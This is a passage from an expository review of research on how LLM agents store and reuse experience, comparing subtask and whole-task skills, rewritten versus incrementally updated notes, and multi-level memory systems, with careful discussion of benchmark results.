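The correlation could also come from differences between the benchmarks. Utility and success were both lowest on AppWorld and highest on KramaBench, so ranking tasks from all the benchmarks together would produce some correlation even if the skills made no difference.

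Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment that kept the tasks the same. They split each store of skills at its median utility and ran the same agents with only the upper or lower half. The upper half gave better results in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points, but the advantage was only 0.9 points in two of the three comparisons with subtask skills. The score may help find weak skills before running an agent, but it predicts only a modest part of an agent's success.

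### More abstract or only smaller

A subtask skill covers fewer steps than a whole-task skill, but it isn't necessarily more abstract. "Log in" is a part of "order weightlifting benches", whereas "order something" is a more general version of it. Both can apply to more tasks than "order weightlifting benches" can, "log in" because other tasks may include that step and "order something" because it doesn't specify the item.

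A skill that covers a whole task is more temporally abstract than one that covers part of it, because it groups a longer sequence of actions into a single unit. But it fits a new task only if all its steps do. If a skill has four parts and each has an independent 70 percent chance of suiting the next task, all four will suit it only 24 percent of the time. Smaller skills let the agent reuse the parts that fit and work out the rest.

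One example from Feng and colleagues combines both differences. After an agent ordered weightlifting benches, the code for the whole task contained the product's name as a default value. The subtask version had separate functions for logging in, filtering the cart and placing the order, none of which mentioned benches. By the paper's measure, subtask skills were generally a little less specific and much more abstract, but that measure is based on how widely a skill's description matches other tasks, regardless of why it matches.

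Some evidence suggests that a skill's size matters however strongly the instructions call for general wording. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simpler instructions that left out the rules for removing task-specific detail. Agents with subtask skills still did better in all 18 combinations of instructions, benchmark and format. A more direct test would compare skills of the same length at different levels of generality, and skills of different lengths at the same level.

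The distinction between size and generality also helps explain why whole-task experience helped in one study and did harm in the other. Kim and colleagues got their best results from insights, which left out nearly all the details of a whole task. The text skills in Feng and colleagues' study were more like instruction manuals, with a sequence of steps, software function names and warnings about unexpected behaviour. Whole-task experience could be useful as general advice but too rigid as a procedure.

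The studies also differ in that GPT-5-mini had three attempts at each task and used memories from other benchmarks, whereas the 11 models had one attempt and used skills from earlier tasks on the same benchmark. Neither study tested general advice drawn from subtasks. Their results are compatible with a rule that experience transfers best when an agent can reuse one part of it without the rest, but the experiments weren't designed to test that rule.

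### Rewriting that erases detail

An agent that keeps adding notes eventually has more than it can use, so some systems ask the model to rewrite all its notes as a shorter document after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong on AppWorld. After 60 rounds, an agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes), and its accuracy was 66.7 percent. In the next round, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no notes.

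This single case doesn't show that every short summary would do as badly as the 122-token one. But each rewrite starts from the previous version, so the model can't recover a detail that an earlier rewrite removed. Even if each rewrite has a 98 percent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only about a 30 percent chance of surviving 60 rewrites.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the full rewrites with small changes to a list. They use one prompt to have the model draw lessons from an attempt and another to have it turn the lessons into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the list and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent, so the software can revise one lesson without changing the others.

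This method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4 percent. A competing method that produces a single optimised prompt reached 46.4 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the two methods also differ in how they learn from mistakes. The longer notes cost less to use than their length suggests, since the computer could reuse its earlier processing of text that hadn't changed. In one test, this reduced the cost of input by 83 percent.

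More detail doesn't help if it is wrong. On a task of labelling financial documents, the method raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when the agent saw the correct answer after each attempt. Without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3 percent, probably because the agent saved misleading lessons.

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions because they can pick out what is relevant. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues instead that irrelevant text competes for a model's limited attention and that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need little detail, and note that one reusable rule may be enough for a number puzzle with a fixed strategy.

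The detailed notes in this study came from the same kind of task the agent would face next, so the names and behaviour of the apps stayed the same. In the study by Kim and colleagues, those details changed between benchmarks. Specific notes become more useful when the agent has plenty of relevant experience, as with the separate records for each fishing spot.

### Storing several levels

If the best level of abstraction depends on how closely a new task resembles earlier ones, an agent could store its experience at several levels and choose between them. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called MCMA. It keeps the original traces, structured notes that still contain details, and abstract notes that combine the common features of similar tasks. It retrieves detailed notes for familiar tasks and abstract notes for unfamiliar ones.

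A separate small model writes the notes. To train it, Liang and colleagues had it write several versions of each experience and measured how well another model performed tasks with each version. A version scored zero if the task failed, and otherwise scored higher when the task took fewer steps. The small model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring versions, while the model carrying out the tasks stayed the same.

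The system was tested mainly on simulated household tasks, such as finding a bowl and putting it on a table. In rooms that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 66 percent without memory to 90 percent with MCMA. The rate was 84 percent when an untrained model wrote the notes, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training that model.

Liang and colleagues also compared levels of abstraction directly by taking notes from the household tasks and using them in BabyAI, a game in which an agent moves through a two-dimensional grid. The agent succeeded 16.7 percent of the time without notes, 13.5 percent with detailed notes and 17.7 percent with abstract ones. These percentages match 16, 13 and 17 successes in 96 tasks. Differences of one and three tasks are too small to show that either kind of note had a real effect.

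The skill of writing notes transferred more clearly than the notes themselves. A note-writing model trained on household tasks raised an agent's average score on simulated science experiments from 19.2 to 27.4, and a model trained on the experiments themselves raised it only slightly more, to 29.2. The household-trained model wrote new notes about the science tasks, so the agent didn't have to apply household knowledge.

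These results don't show how much choosing the level contributes, because the main tests did not compare similarity-based selection with always using one level. They varied how the system organised its notes and trained the model that writes them. Liang and colleagues designed the selection rule by hand and suggest that a future system could learn it.

Selecting memories by similarity can also mislead an agent, because two tasks can look alike but differ in the detail that matters. The same problem led an agent to apply an R workflow to a C++ program. More elaborate methods don't necessarily solve this. When Kim and colleagues had a model choose the three most helpful of 20 memories, the agent solved 178 of 290 tasks, compared with 187 when it used the three most similar. Rewriting the retrieved memories to suit the new task resulted in 181. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent can't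 easily predict at the start of a long task what it will need to know later, so it may do better to look up memories at each step.
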